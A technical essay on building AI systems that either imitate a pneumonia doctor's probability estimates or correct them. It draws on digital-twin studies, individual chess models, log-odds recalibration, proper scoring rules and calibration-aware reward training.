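The AI should give a corrected probability when someone will rely on the figure as the chance of disease and the hospital has good evidence for the correction. That evidence should come from patients like the present one, whom the hospital tested for pneumonia whether or not the doctor suspected it. The correction should start from the doctor's estimate, or from information at least as good as hers, so that it doesn't lose what she noticed. The hospital also needs some reason to think the rates have not changed since it measured them.

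The AI should report both the doctor's probability and the corrected one when the reader can weigh them and there is a real chance that the doctor knows more than the hospital's data shows. It should also report both when the correction rests on few cases. It should label each figure with its source.

| Situation | What the system gives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students ask how the doctor would judge a patient | 90% or 20%, as her opinion | They want to learn how she thinks |
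| The system advises patients on the night shift | 60% or 5%, as the hospital's estimate | Patients rely on the number, and the doctor has not examined them |
| The doctor has examined the patient and discusses him with a colleague | Both figures | She may have noticed a broken leg |
| The system orders treatment without a reader | It acts on 60% or 5% | It needs a single figure, and this one matches outcomes |
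| An outbreak has begun | Both figures, with a warning that the correction may be out of date | The old rates may no longer apply |

The evidence for correcting the pneumonia doctor's probabilities is strong, because her errors of 30 and 15 percentage points are far larger than chance could explain. When she has examined a patient and found a decisive fact missing from the chart, the system can let her record it as an exception. The hospital should count how often these exceptions turn out to be right, and restrict them if they are no more accurate than its own figures.

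The system will not have such evidence for everything she diagnoses. Suppose she gives a patient a 30% chance of a rare fungal infection that the hospital has seen six times. Her record with pneumonia suggests 30% may be too high, but she could easily judge rare infections differently. The system should report her 30% as an opinion that nobody has checked against outcomes, and leave the treatment decision to a doctor.

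## How to train a faithful copy

A simulation that teaches students how the pneumonia doctor judges patients should reproduce her errors, but training does not reliably produce such a copy. Language models that imitate a particular person tend to drift toward the answer that a typical or well-informed person would give, and they can lose the errors the hospital wants to keep.

### When the errors are worth keeping

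The doctor can also learn from a faithful copy of herself. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, trained models of individual chess players and suggested using them to pick training exercises. The most useful exercises would be blunders that a player's own model predicts but a general model does not. Other players avoid these mistakes, so the player can probably learn to avoid them too. A hospital could compare the doctor's copy with a model of her colleagues and build practice cases from patients for whom only her copy's figure is much too high.

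Researchers can use a copy to study what causes an expert's errors. They could remove the fever from thousands of charts and see how far the copy's figures fall. Reviewing that many charts would take the doctor months. They would still need to show her a few of the altered charts, because the copy may weigh fever differently than she does.

An agent that represents someone in her own affairs needs her attitude to risk, but it needs her mistaken probabilities only if she wants it to act exactly as she would.

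A copy that predicts someone's mistakes also gives other people power over her. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that people could use a model of someone to rehearse meeting her, or replace her work with the model's. A drug company could try out sales pitches on a copy of the pneumonia doctor until it found one that led the copy to prescribe its drug. The hospital should therefore ask for the doctor's consent and control who can use the copy.

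### What to record

The hospital should record the doctor's probability for each patient as well as her decision, because a model cannot recover her probabilities from her verdicts or prescriptions alone.

The record should contain everything she knew when she made the judgment, and nothing that arrived later. If she listened to the patient's lungs, she should dictate what she heard. If a laboratory result came back the next morning, the developer should remove it from the training example, or the model will learn to connect her figure with a fact she did not have. The record should also include the time of day and the number of patients waiting, since she may judge differently when she is tired.

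Finally, the hospital should mix some repeated charts into the doctor's pile to measure her random slips, leaving several weeks between the two judgments. How much her answers to the same chart differ limits how well any copy can predict her.

### Why repeated judgments set a ceiling

Psychologists commonly treat an observed answer, X, as a stable part, T, plus random error, E. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite this model in their study of AI survey respondents:

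X = T + E

If the errors are independent and equally large on both occasions, the two ratings have only T in common. The correlation between them is then the share of the variance that comes from the stable part:

repeatability = variance of T / variance of X

A perfect copy of the stable part would output T itself. Its correlation with a single rating is the square root of the repeatability:

highest possible correlation = √repeatability

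If the doctor's ratings of the same cases correlate at 0.80 when she repeats them, the ceiling on the copy's correlation with her ratings is √0.80, or about 0.89. The ceiling is higher than 0.80 because random error affects both of her ratings when they are compared with each other, but only one side when a rating is compared with the copy. A copy can therefore predict her next rating better than her own previous rating does.

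The developer can use the ceiling to interpret a disappointing result. Suppose the copy correlates 0.72 with the expert's single ratings. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.89 gives about 0.80, which estimates how closely the copy follows the stable part of her judgment. More training may still help. If the copy correlates 0.88, it has almost nothing left to learn except her random slips.

With 100 repeated charts, a correlation of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the hospital does not need to repeat every chart. Averaging two ratings of each test chart would also raise the ceiling from 0.89 to 0.94, because some of the random error cancels out. But if she remembers the charts, her two ratings will agree more than they otherwise would, and the ceiling will look higher than it is.

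Whether the copy should make random slips depends on its purpose. It should give the expert's typical figure if it is meant to predict what she usually thinks. To show students how much her figures vary, it should learn the range she gives for similar patients and draw its answers from that range.

### Behaviour, self-description or ratings

In the third paper of their report on risk, Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three ways to fit an AI to a person's attitude to risk, each of which needs a different kind of data.

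| Method | What the person provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of behaviour | Records of real decisions | The records may omit the options she rejected and her reasons |
| Prompting | A description of herself | She may not know her own attitude or how to describe it |
| Preference modelling | Choices between options the developer presents | Hypothetical choices often differ from real ones |

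Imitation trains the copy on the same kind of decisions it will make, but a developer can infer too much from them. An investor who bought one stock out of thousands probably never considered most of the others, so her purchase does not show that she preferred that stock to each of them.

Prompting is quick, but models tend to apply an instruction too widely. An agent told to be careful with a user's savings may also send her to the airport five hours early. Prompting is also harder for the pneumonia doctor because she does not know she overestimates risk. She might describe herself as thorough, but a model could not infer from that that it should estimate the risk for the 800 lower-risk patients at 20%. A prompt with fifty of her past judgments would be more informative.

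Preference modelling helps when people can recognise what they want but cannot produce it. For example, someone may know which of two songs she prefers but be unable to write either. The developer asks people to choose between pairs of options and infers a reward function from their choices. Economists usually use lotteries as the options when they measure attitudes to risk.

In an experiment by Holt and Laury, people made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning each lottery's higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone neutral about risk would switch to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice, where its average payment first exceeds the safer one's ($1.98 against $1.80). A cautious person would switch later.

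Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on such choices when no money is at stake. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would really receive the winnings. Raising the stakes also made people more cautious, but only when the money was real. Which people appear most cautious also depends on how they are asked, so a developer could not fix the problem by adding the same amount to everyone's caution score.

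Asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 works better. Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans this question, and the answers were a fairly reliable measure of their general willingness to take risks. The answers may be steadier because people can draw on years of their own behaviour and don't have to do any arithmetic. The question is still a rough guide, since the same people's answers about driving, health, money and other areas correlated with one another at only about 0.5, and a single common factor explained about 60% of the variation.

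Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose using the 0–10 answer to sort users into five broad classes, each with a ready-made agent. In their example, the agent for someone who answers 0 or 1 brings her to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the agent for someone who answers 9 or 10 brings her one hour before. The agent then adjusts to what the user does in that area of life, but doesn't apply the adjustment to other areas.

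Five classes are too coarse to tell a doctor who treats at a 4% risk from one who treats at 10%. A general question about her life could also mislead, since the French general practitioners in an earlier example said they took fewer risks with their patients' health than with their own. The hospital still has to ask her whether she would treat patients at stated risks, although these choices are hypothetical too. It can make her answers more reliable by describing patients like those she sees every day, accepting a range such as "between 3% and 6%", and checking that range against her real prescriptions.

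### Chess models that make a player's mistakes

Chess provides the best evidence that a model can learn human errors, because websites have recorded billions of games and a chess engine can measure how bad each move was. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program built to predict the move a person made instead of the best move. Its developers trained a separate version for each rating band, and each version was most accurate for players near its own level. Accuracy was lowest when the version trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, but it still matched 46% of them. No conventional engine in the study did better than that at any level.

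*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of moves. It uses both players' ratings and the recent positions, but not the players' identities.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tuned Maia to individual players. The table shows how often the models matched each player's moves, by the number of games the player had played.

| Games by the player | Best general version of Maia | Model of the individual |
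|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns. With 5,000 or more, it helped.

The individual models also learned mistakes. *Maia-2* (2024) notes that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones because they are more random. The individual models had the same difficulty, but they beat the general versions on moves of every quality, including serious blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues then took 100 games by one of 400 players and checked whose model predicted the moves best. This identified the right player 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% when they used only the blunders. A player's blunders are therefore distinctive enough to identify her, and a model can reproduce some of that pattern.

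Few experts have left as many records as these players. Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) needed only 20 games. They trained a model on a varied set of players with long histories. For each new player, a second network found the most similar player in this set, and training started from that player's settings. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Earlier work had needed 5,000 games for a comparable gain.

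A hospital could do the same. It would train a model on many doctors, take the model's imitation of the colleague whose judgments are most like the pneumonia doctor's, and adjust it with a few hundred of her cases. But the copy may keep the colleague's errors wherever her cases are scarce. If she has judged only five patients with asthma, the copy's estimates for asthma patients will mostly reflect the colleague's judgments.

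Even a perfect copy would not match every move, because people do not always play the same move in the same position. The player from the earlier example plays a good move 70% of the time and each of three bad moves 10% of the time. A copy that always plays the good move matches her 70% of the time, while a copy that plays each move as often as she does matches her only 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time. A developer who selects the copy with the most matches will therefore choose the first one, which never plays the bad moves.

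Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found a similar conflict in models of 16 champions. When the models searched through possible continuations, the share of their moves that matched the champion's fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but their overall mix of moves came closer to the champion's. The researchers caution that their measure of the mix may smooth out some differences.

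### Digital twins of real people

Language models that imitate a specific person are often called digital twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins that were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* cites interview-based twins that scored 0.83 on a similar relative scale for survey questions. But a model given only demographic facts about the same people scored 0.74, so most of that accuracy did not depend on knowing the individual.

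Peng and colleagues made this comparison on new questions. To measure accuracy, they subtracted the average gap between the twin's answers and the person's, as a share of the scale, from 1.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
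| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy, though they helped the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might give 3 for both. Their twins might give 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person.

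These correlations compare different people answering the same question. A copy of a doctor has to match one person's judgments across many cases, so a hospital should not compare the 0.20 with its ceiling of 0.89. The hospital should find out how well a model does without any information about the doctor before it credits the copy with resembling her.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of the model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Newer models and further training on the participants' data made little difference. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a low average error on personality questionnaires is not evidence that a model imitates individuals, because it can achieve that by staying close to typical scores.

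Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of 14,000 real Europeans and compared the models' answers to 15 questions about attitudes with the people's own. The models answered more like a typical person with each profile than like the individual. Their answers had correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with the individual's answers, but of 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with that profile. People's own answers had a correlation of only 0.44 with that average.

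This test was harder than the hospital's would be, because a profile of 31 attributes leaves out most of what makes someone an individual. Even the best estimate from the profiles would have reached only 0.44. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of prompts such as "You are a cautious emergency doctor with twenty years of experience", which may produce the typical answer of such doctors. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly did not restore the missing differences between individuals. It added only 12% as much variation as the profiles had left unexplained among real people.

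Training on a person's actual choices is more promising. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. For people outside its training data, the model's predictions were better than those of off-the-shelf models, and the improvement depended on giving it earlier choices from the person being predicted. The gains were modest, but they suggest that some habits carry over from one kind of decision to another.

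### Twins that are too sensible

A twin may also be more accurate than the person it copies. Peng and colleagues found that twins answered perfectly on questions where the real participants made mistakes, and favoured answers reflecting strong quantitative reasoning. The twins also failed to reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose the middle option when someone adds a more extreme one.

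The twins showed some biases only in famous experiments. People tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins did this strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the published result. A hospital that tests its copy on textbook examples of medical bias could therefore wrongly conclude that the copy shares the doctor's errors, when it is only reproducing published findings.

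However, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that models told to act like humans reproduced human biases accurately but mostly failed to reproduce how those biases change under mental strain. A copy could therefore match the pneumonia doctor's judgments on a quiet morning but not at the end of a night shift.

### Confidence that comes with the role

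The role in a prompt can change a model's confidence without changing its knowledge. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models to answer sets of ten science questions and, separately, to estimate how many they would get right. The models did both tasks as an "expert", a "layman" and a "randomly chosen person". They were more confident as experts and less confident as laymen, although their accuracy was about the same in each role.

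Demographic roles had similar effects. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet expressed less confidence when they played women than when they played men, and less when they played people under 25 or over 54 than when they played people aged 25 to 54. GPT-4o showed much smaller differences. All three models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently. A developer can easily check by changing the role and keeping the charts the same.

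The check matters because the stereotype may be the opposite of the truth. The pneumonia doctor is slightly underconfident overall, so if the word "expert" in the prompt raises the model's confidence, the copy will become less like her.

### Recognising and repairing a bad copy

A failed copy is usually smoother, more extreme or more sensible than the person. Suppose the hospital trains three copies of the pneumonia doctor, one with each fault. The smoother copy moves each of her figures halfway toward her average of 34%. The more extreme copy has learned from her verdicts. The more sensible copy gives the true frequencies because it relies on its medical knowledge.

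| | For the 200 | For the 800 | Average gap from her figures | Patients treated at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 90% | 20% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Smoother copy | 62% | 27% | 11 points | 1,000 |
| More extreme copy | about 100% | about 0% | 18 points | 200 |
| More sensible copy | 60% | 5% | 18 points | 200 |

All three copies correlate perfectly with her figures, because each gives the two groups different figures in the right order. The average gap does not distinguish the extreme copy from the sensible one, and the smoother copy would prescribe exactly as she does. The developer has to compare the figures group by group to see what went wrong.

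If a copy ranks patients in the same order as she does, the developer can repair it without more training. He sets aside some of her judgments, compares them with the copy's figures for the same patients, and fits a function that converts the copy's figures into hers. For the smoother copy, the function turns 62% into 90% and 27% into 20%. This works like recalibration, except that the target is what she would say instead of how often patients are ill.

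No such function can help if the copy gives the same figure to two patients she would tell apart. The developer then has to find out what she noticed about them and add it to the records.

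## How to train a corrected system

A corrected system for the night shift should sort patients as the pneumonia doctor does, but put their chances of pneumonia at 60% and 5% where she would say 90% and 20%. The hospital can try to improve her judgment before a model copies it, adjust her figures after she writes them, or train the model on diagnoses. Whichever it chooses, it must correct her beliefs without changing her preferences.

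### Improving the expert before copying her

If the doctor's own estimates matched outcomes, a faithful copy of her would need no correction. An hour of training made the Good Judgment Project's volunteers less overconfident, but experiments in medicine have been less encouraging.

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave 69 residents in general practice 12 difficult written cases. The residents diagnosed each case and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. After each case, a random half saw the correct diagnosis next to their own. Both groups diagnosed about 42% of the cases correctly. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is perfect calibration, overconfidence averaged 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without. That difference could be due to chance, and the groups were too small to show whether feedback removed most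 of the overconfidence or none of it.

A further analysis suggests that feedback made the residents more cautious in general. On cases they had diagnosed correctly, their confidence was too low by 0.35 with feedback and by 0.25 without. An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues found that feedback improved calibration, but its cases were easy, so participants could be well calibrated by giving every diagnosis a high confidence rating.

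Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tested whether thinking again helps. They showed 12 images of skin lesions to 61 final-year medical students in Brazil and allowed 30 seconds for a first diagnosis. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing the evidence for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives. The other group looked for medical terms in a puzzle.

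The students who reflected got 50% of their final diagnoses right, and the others got 38%. About half of that gap already existed in their first diagnoses, when the two groups got 46% and 40% right. Reflection had no clear effect on overconfidence, which was 15 points in one group and 20 in the other. On the harder images, both groups were overconfident by more than 30 points.

Neither experiment tested the feedback the pneumonia doctor needs most, which is how often patients she gives a 90% chance of pneumonia turn out to have it. The hospital could easily tell her this. It could also ask her to reflect before she writes the figures the model will copy, because reflection may help her sort patients better. But if her figures change, the hospital has to measure their accuracy again, because the old correction would lower figures that had become accurate.

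### Correcting her figures afterwards

Recalibration does not require the doctor to change. The hospital fits the straight line in log-odds to her past figures and applies it to new ones. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe this as a widely used method. In terms of odds, the line is:

corrected odds = e^β × (stated odds)^α

For the pneumonia doctor, α is 0.93 and β is −1.65. Her estimate of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which the formula turns into 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

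Her slope is so close to 1 that dividing her odds by a single number nearly corrects them. If the hospital divides her odds by 5.25, her 90% becomes 63% and her 20% becomes 4.5%. The 5.25 is the ratio of healthy to ill patients among the 1,000 (840 / 160). She judges roughly as if half of her patients had pneumonia, and the division replaces that assumption with the real rate.

An analyst usually fits the line by logistic regression, which finds the α and β that make the recorded diagnoses most probable. Figures of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the analyst must first replace them with something like 1% and 99%. The fitted line is least certain where the doctor has given few figures. For example, it would turn 50% into 16%, but she has never said 50%, so the analyst cannot check this against her records.

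Correcting her figures lowers her Brier score by about 30%, from 0.122 to 0.086. Most experts have less to gain. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied prediction markets on whether people would achieve their own goals, and found that the markets overestimated how often they did. A correction fitted to markets from before 2025 improved the Brier score of later ones by only 1.5%. This is because the prices mostly did a poor job of separating successes from failures, which recalibration can't fix.

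### When a correction breaks the laws of probability

Suppose the doctor is sure that a patient's cough has exactly one of three causes, pneumonia, bronchitis or asthma, and gives each a probability of one third. If the hospital applies her line to all three probabilities, each falls to about 9%. They then add up to 27%, although one of the three causes must be the right one. Rescaling them to total 100% only returns each to one third.

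Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that any correction that depends only on the stated number has this problem. Suppose that exactly one of n events must happen, and that the doctor gives each a probability of 1/n. A correction f changes each to f(1/n). The corrected figures must still add up to 1, so:

n × f(1/n) = 1, and therefore f(1/n) = 1/n

Now take the event that one of k of these possibilities happens. Its corrected probability must equal the sum of its parts:

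f(k/n) = k × f(1/n) = k/n

The correction therefore leaves every such fraction as it was.

The proof assumes the doctor's original figures obey the laws of probability. Kadane and Fischhoff accept that people's figures often do not, and that a correction might then be useful. But they warn that such figures depend on how someone asks for them and on how hard the questions are. Because of the hard-easy effect, a correction learned from hard cases can worsen the figures for easy cases.

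The hospital can avoid the contradiction by applying the line only to pneumonia. Kadane and Fischhoff describe a forecaster who predicts rain too often. Someone can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the 20% chance of no rain to 30%, as long as they do not lower every 80% to 70% regardless of the event. For the patient with three possible causes, the chance of pneumonia becomes 9%, and the hospital can divide the other 91% between bronchitis and asthma in the same ratio as the doctor's estimates. The figures then add up to 100%, but the hospital would still have to check them against diagnoses, since the doctor may overestimate asthma too.

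For questions with many possible answers, Han and Budescu use a single parameter to make a whole distribution more or less extreme. Their method leaves a probability unchanged if it equals one divided by the number of answers. They applied it to running totals of the probabilities in economists' forecasts, so the results always added up to 100%. The method could correct an economist whose forecasts are too narrow, but it would not help with the three causes of a cough, because it would leave each probability at one third.

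Combining several experts' forecasts can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, three experts each give 50% to a different one of three exclusive events and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their log-odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Averaging their probabilities gives each event one third, for a total of 100%.

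Kadane and Fischhoff would rather help people give better figures in the first place, through quick feedback and a reason to be candid. The experiment with residents does not refute them, because it tested quick feedback without any reward for candour. But until someone shows that their approach works on difficult medical cases, the hospital will probably need a correction too.

### Making averaged forecasts more extreme

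When many people forecast the same event, their average is often too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why. Random errors tend to pull forecasts near 0% or 100% toward the middle. Each forecaster also stays closer to 50% to allow for not knowing what the others know, and averaging doesn't remove this adjustment, even though the group has more information than any member.

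Suppose half of patients of a certain kind have pneumonia. Three doctors each learn one independent fact about such a patient, and each estimates a 70% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 7 to 3. Together, the three facts justify odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93%. If all three doctors had looked at the same X-ray instead, their agreement would add nothing and 70% would be right. The correct adjustment therefore depends on how much their information overlaps.

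*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula with one adjustable number for combining forecasts. The formula did better than several widely used methods at combining more than 1,300 experts' predictions of 69 geopolitical events.

The adjustment should usually move away from the base rate, which is how common the event is, instead of away from 50%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* makes this point, which matters a lot for uncommon diseases. Suppose 16% of patients have pneumonia, and two doctors with independent evidence both put a patient at 30%. Each doctor's evidence raises the probability above the base rate, and together their evidence justifies 49%. Doubling the log-odds of their average would instead push it away from 50%, down to about 16%.

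This adjustment is wrong for a single doctor's figures. Doubling the pneumonia doctor's log-odds would raise her 90% to 99%. The adjustment could also harm a system that averages many doctors if they all overestimate pneumonia, because averaging would not remove their shared error.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The hospital can also build the correction into the model by training it to give probabilities that match diagnoses. This training needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability.

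The Brier score is proper. If a patient's true probability is r and the model states q, the expected penalty is:

r × (1 − q)² + (1 − r) × q² = (q − r)² + r × (1 − r)

If a model outputs probability q for an event whose true probability is r, its expected squared-error penalty is r × (1 − r) + (q − r)². The model cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals r, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. For patients with a 60% chance of pneumonia, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model outputs 60% and 0.33 if it outputs 90%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the same result to train AI agents to predict whether they will succeed.

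Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the probability and the outcome, without squaring. For the same patients, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so a model trained on this score would learn to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty grows without limit as the model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty.

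When the diagnoses are known, the developer can adjust the model directly to improve its score. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that both methods reach the same optimum, but direct adjustment avoids the random variation that comes from trying out answers. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model reasons in words before it gives a probability, because it can improve the reasoning as well.

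### Rewarding a model for knowing how sure to be

Developers often train reasoning models by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q as well, and subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right.

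The logarithmic score would not work in this formula. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem while using the logarithmic score. The model answered first, and training changed only the confidence it stated afterwards. The table shows the calibration error in both studies, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

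| Training | Test questions | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, on questions about several documents | Same kind | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| | Six other kinds, average | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, on trivia | Same kind | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| | Medical exams | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| | Common sense | 0.28 | 0.29 |

By the same measure, the pneumonia doctor's calibration error is 0.18. Training nearly eliminated the models' error on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones they were sometimes worse calibrated than she is. These were small models from 2024, and the tests measured their confidence in their own answers rather than their ability to estimate the chance of a disease.

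*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes runs in which this training went wrong. In one, accuracy peaked after about 400 steps and then fell while the Brier score continued to improve. In another, a small model learned to state only three confidence levels: 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

### Raters who prefer confident answers

Later training can undo good calibration. Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences to score another model's answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence ratings to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident version higher, even when people had rejected the answer. A model trained to raise these scores would learn to express high confidence.

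Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the reward model further, so that it favours high confidence on answers people preferred and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other scores the answer without its confidence rating, then rewards high confidence if the score is above the recent average and penalises it if the score is below. Both reduced calibration error without a significant loss of accuracy.

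Neither remedy uses outcomes, so each can only match the model's confidence to what the raters liked. If the pneumonia doctor did the rating, the model would learn to be confident in her overestimates. The hospital should therefore check the system's calibration again after any training on preferences.

### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting questions are good training material because their answers eventually become known. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model with five proper scoring rules. The model trained on 7,076 questions about news events and saw only information from before each event. The table shows results for three of the rules on 965 other questions.

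| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.72 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.74 |
| A rule that emphasises probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.74 |

All five rules reward honesty equally in theory, but they produced models with different strengths. The Brier-trained model seemed to extract more information from the news, while the model trained on the logarithmic score gave less erratic forecasts. The researchers repeated the training for only these two rules, and this difference appeared again, but small differences in overall score did not. A hospital whose treatment threshold is 4% or 10% should in any case be wary of a rule that emphasises probabilities near 50%.

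*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) also trains the model to search for evidence. It divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, which comes from missing evidence, and a reporting gap, which comes from stating a probability that the forecaster's evidence does not support. Recalibration can close only the reporting gap. The training improved both search and reporting, and raised accuracy from 42% to 51% on events from spring 2026.

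They also found a problem with GRPO, a popular training method. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets credit for how far its score exceeds the group's average. The standard version then divides this credit by the spread of the group's scores, which changes the probability the model is trained to give.

Suppose a patient's true chance of pneumonia is 60%, and the model's answers vary slightly around that figure. Their Brier scores vary 1.5 times as much if the patient is healthy as if he is ill. Dividing by the spread of the scores therefore gives the ill outcome too much weight, and training pushes the answers towards about 69%. Once they reach 69%, the target moves to about 77%. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the division made probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have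 missed the problem.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that training on about 2,100 questions reduced a small model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of every leading model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. But a trained forecaster can still become overconfident as it works. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), one model's confidence rose from 70% to 75% during its research on 229 questions, while its Brier score worsened slightly.

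A model trained on one disease may not be calibrated on others. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, calibration carried over from one scientific field to another, although discrimination did not. But about half of the claims in every field were true, so the models may have learned only to centre their answers on 50%. That would not keep a model calibrated across diseases, which differ greatly in how common they are.

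It is unclear whether this training is worth the extra effort over recalibrating an ordinary model. In the experiments on trivia, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state was as well calibrated as the retrained model on familiar questions but worse on medical ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for a comparison that gives both approaches the same data, model and compute. A hospital with 1,000 patients should probably start with recalibration, because it requires estimating only two numbers.

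### Asking a model for several estimates

A simpler idea is to ask a model for several estimates and average them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared single answers with averages of five weighted estimates, using models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only one of the 45 planned tests showed a difference large enough to matter by the standard set in advance, and in that test the averages were worse.

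In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that combine a base rate with a test result. The weights barely changed the average, so the increase came from asking for them. Having the model work through the arithmetic in a few steps nearly eliminated the error.

Even without this damage, averaging would leave the pneumonia doctor's overestimate in a copy of her, since all the estimates would share it.

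### Keeping probabilities and thresholds apart

The corrected system needs one part that estimates the probability of pneumonia and another that holds the probability threshold for acting. The hospital trains the estimator on diagnoses and sets the threshold from people's answers about what they would do at stated risks. The hospital can then correct a belief about risk without changing a preference about when to act.

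The hospital could leave the doctor's figures uncorrected and treat only patients she puts above 36%, which would produce the prescriptions it wants from a 10% threshold on corrected figures. But anyone who saw the 36% threshold would think the hospital cared little about missed cases. The hospital would also have to recalculate the threshold whenever the doctor's calibration or the harm of antibiotics changed.

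Training the probabilities by rewarding good treatment decisions is also a mistake. If the system treats everyone with a probability above 10%, it makes the same decision at 60% as at 90%, so the reward does not train it to output the accurate figure.

Preferences can also get into the probabilities through the weights in the training. Suppose a developer dislikes missed cases and counts the squared error for ill patients w times as heavily. The model then gets the best score by stating:

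q = w × r / (w × r + 1 − r)

If w is 9, the model learns to output 32% for patients whose real chance is 5%. Anyone who then applies a low threshold to that figure double-counts the preference for avoiding missed cases.

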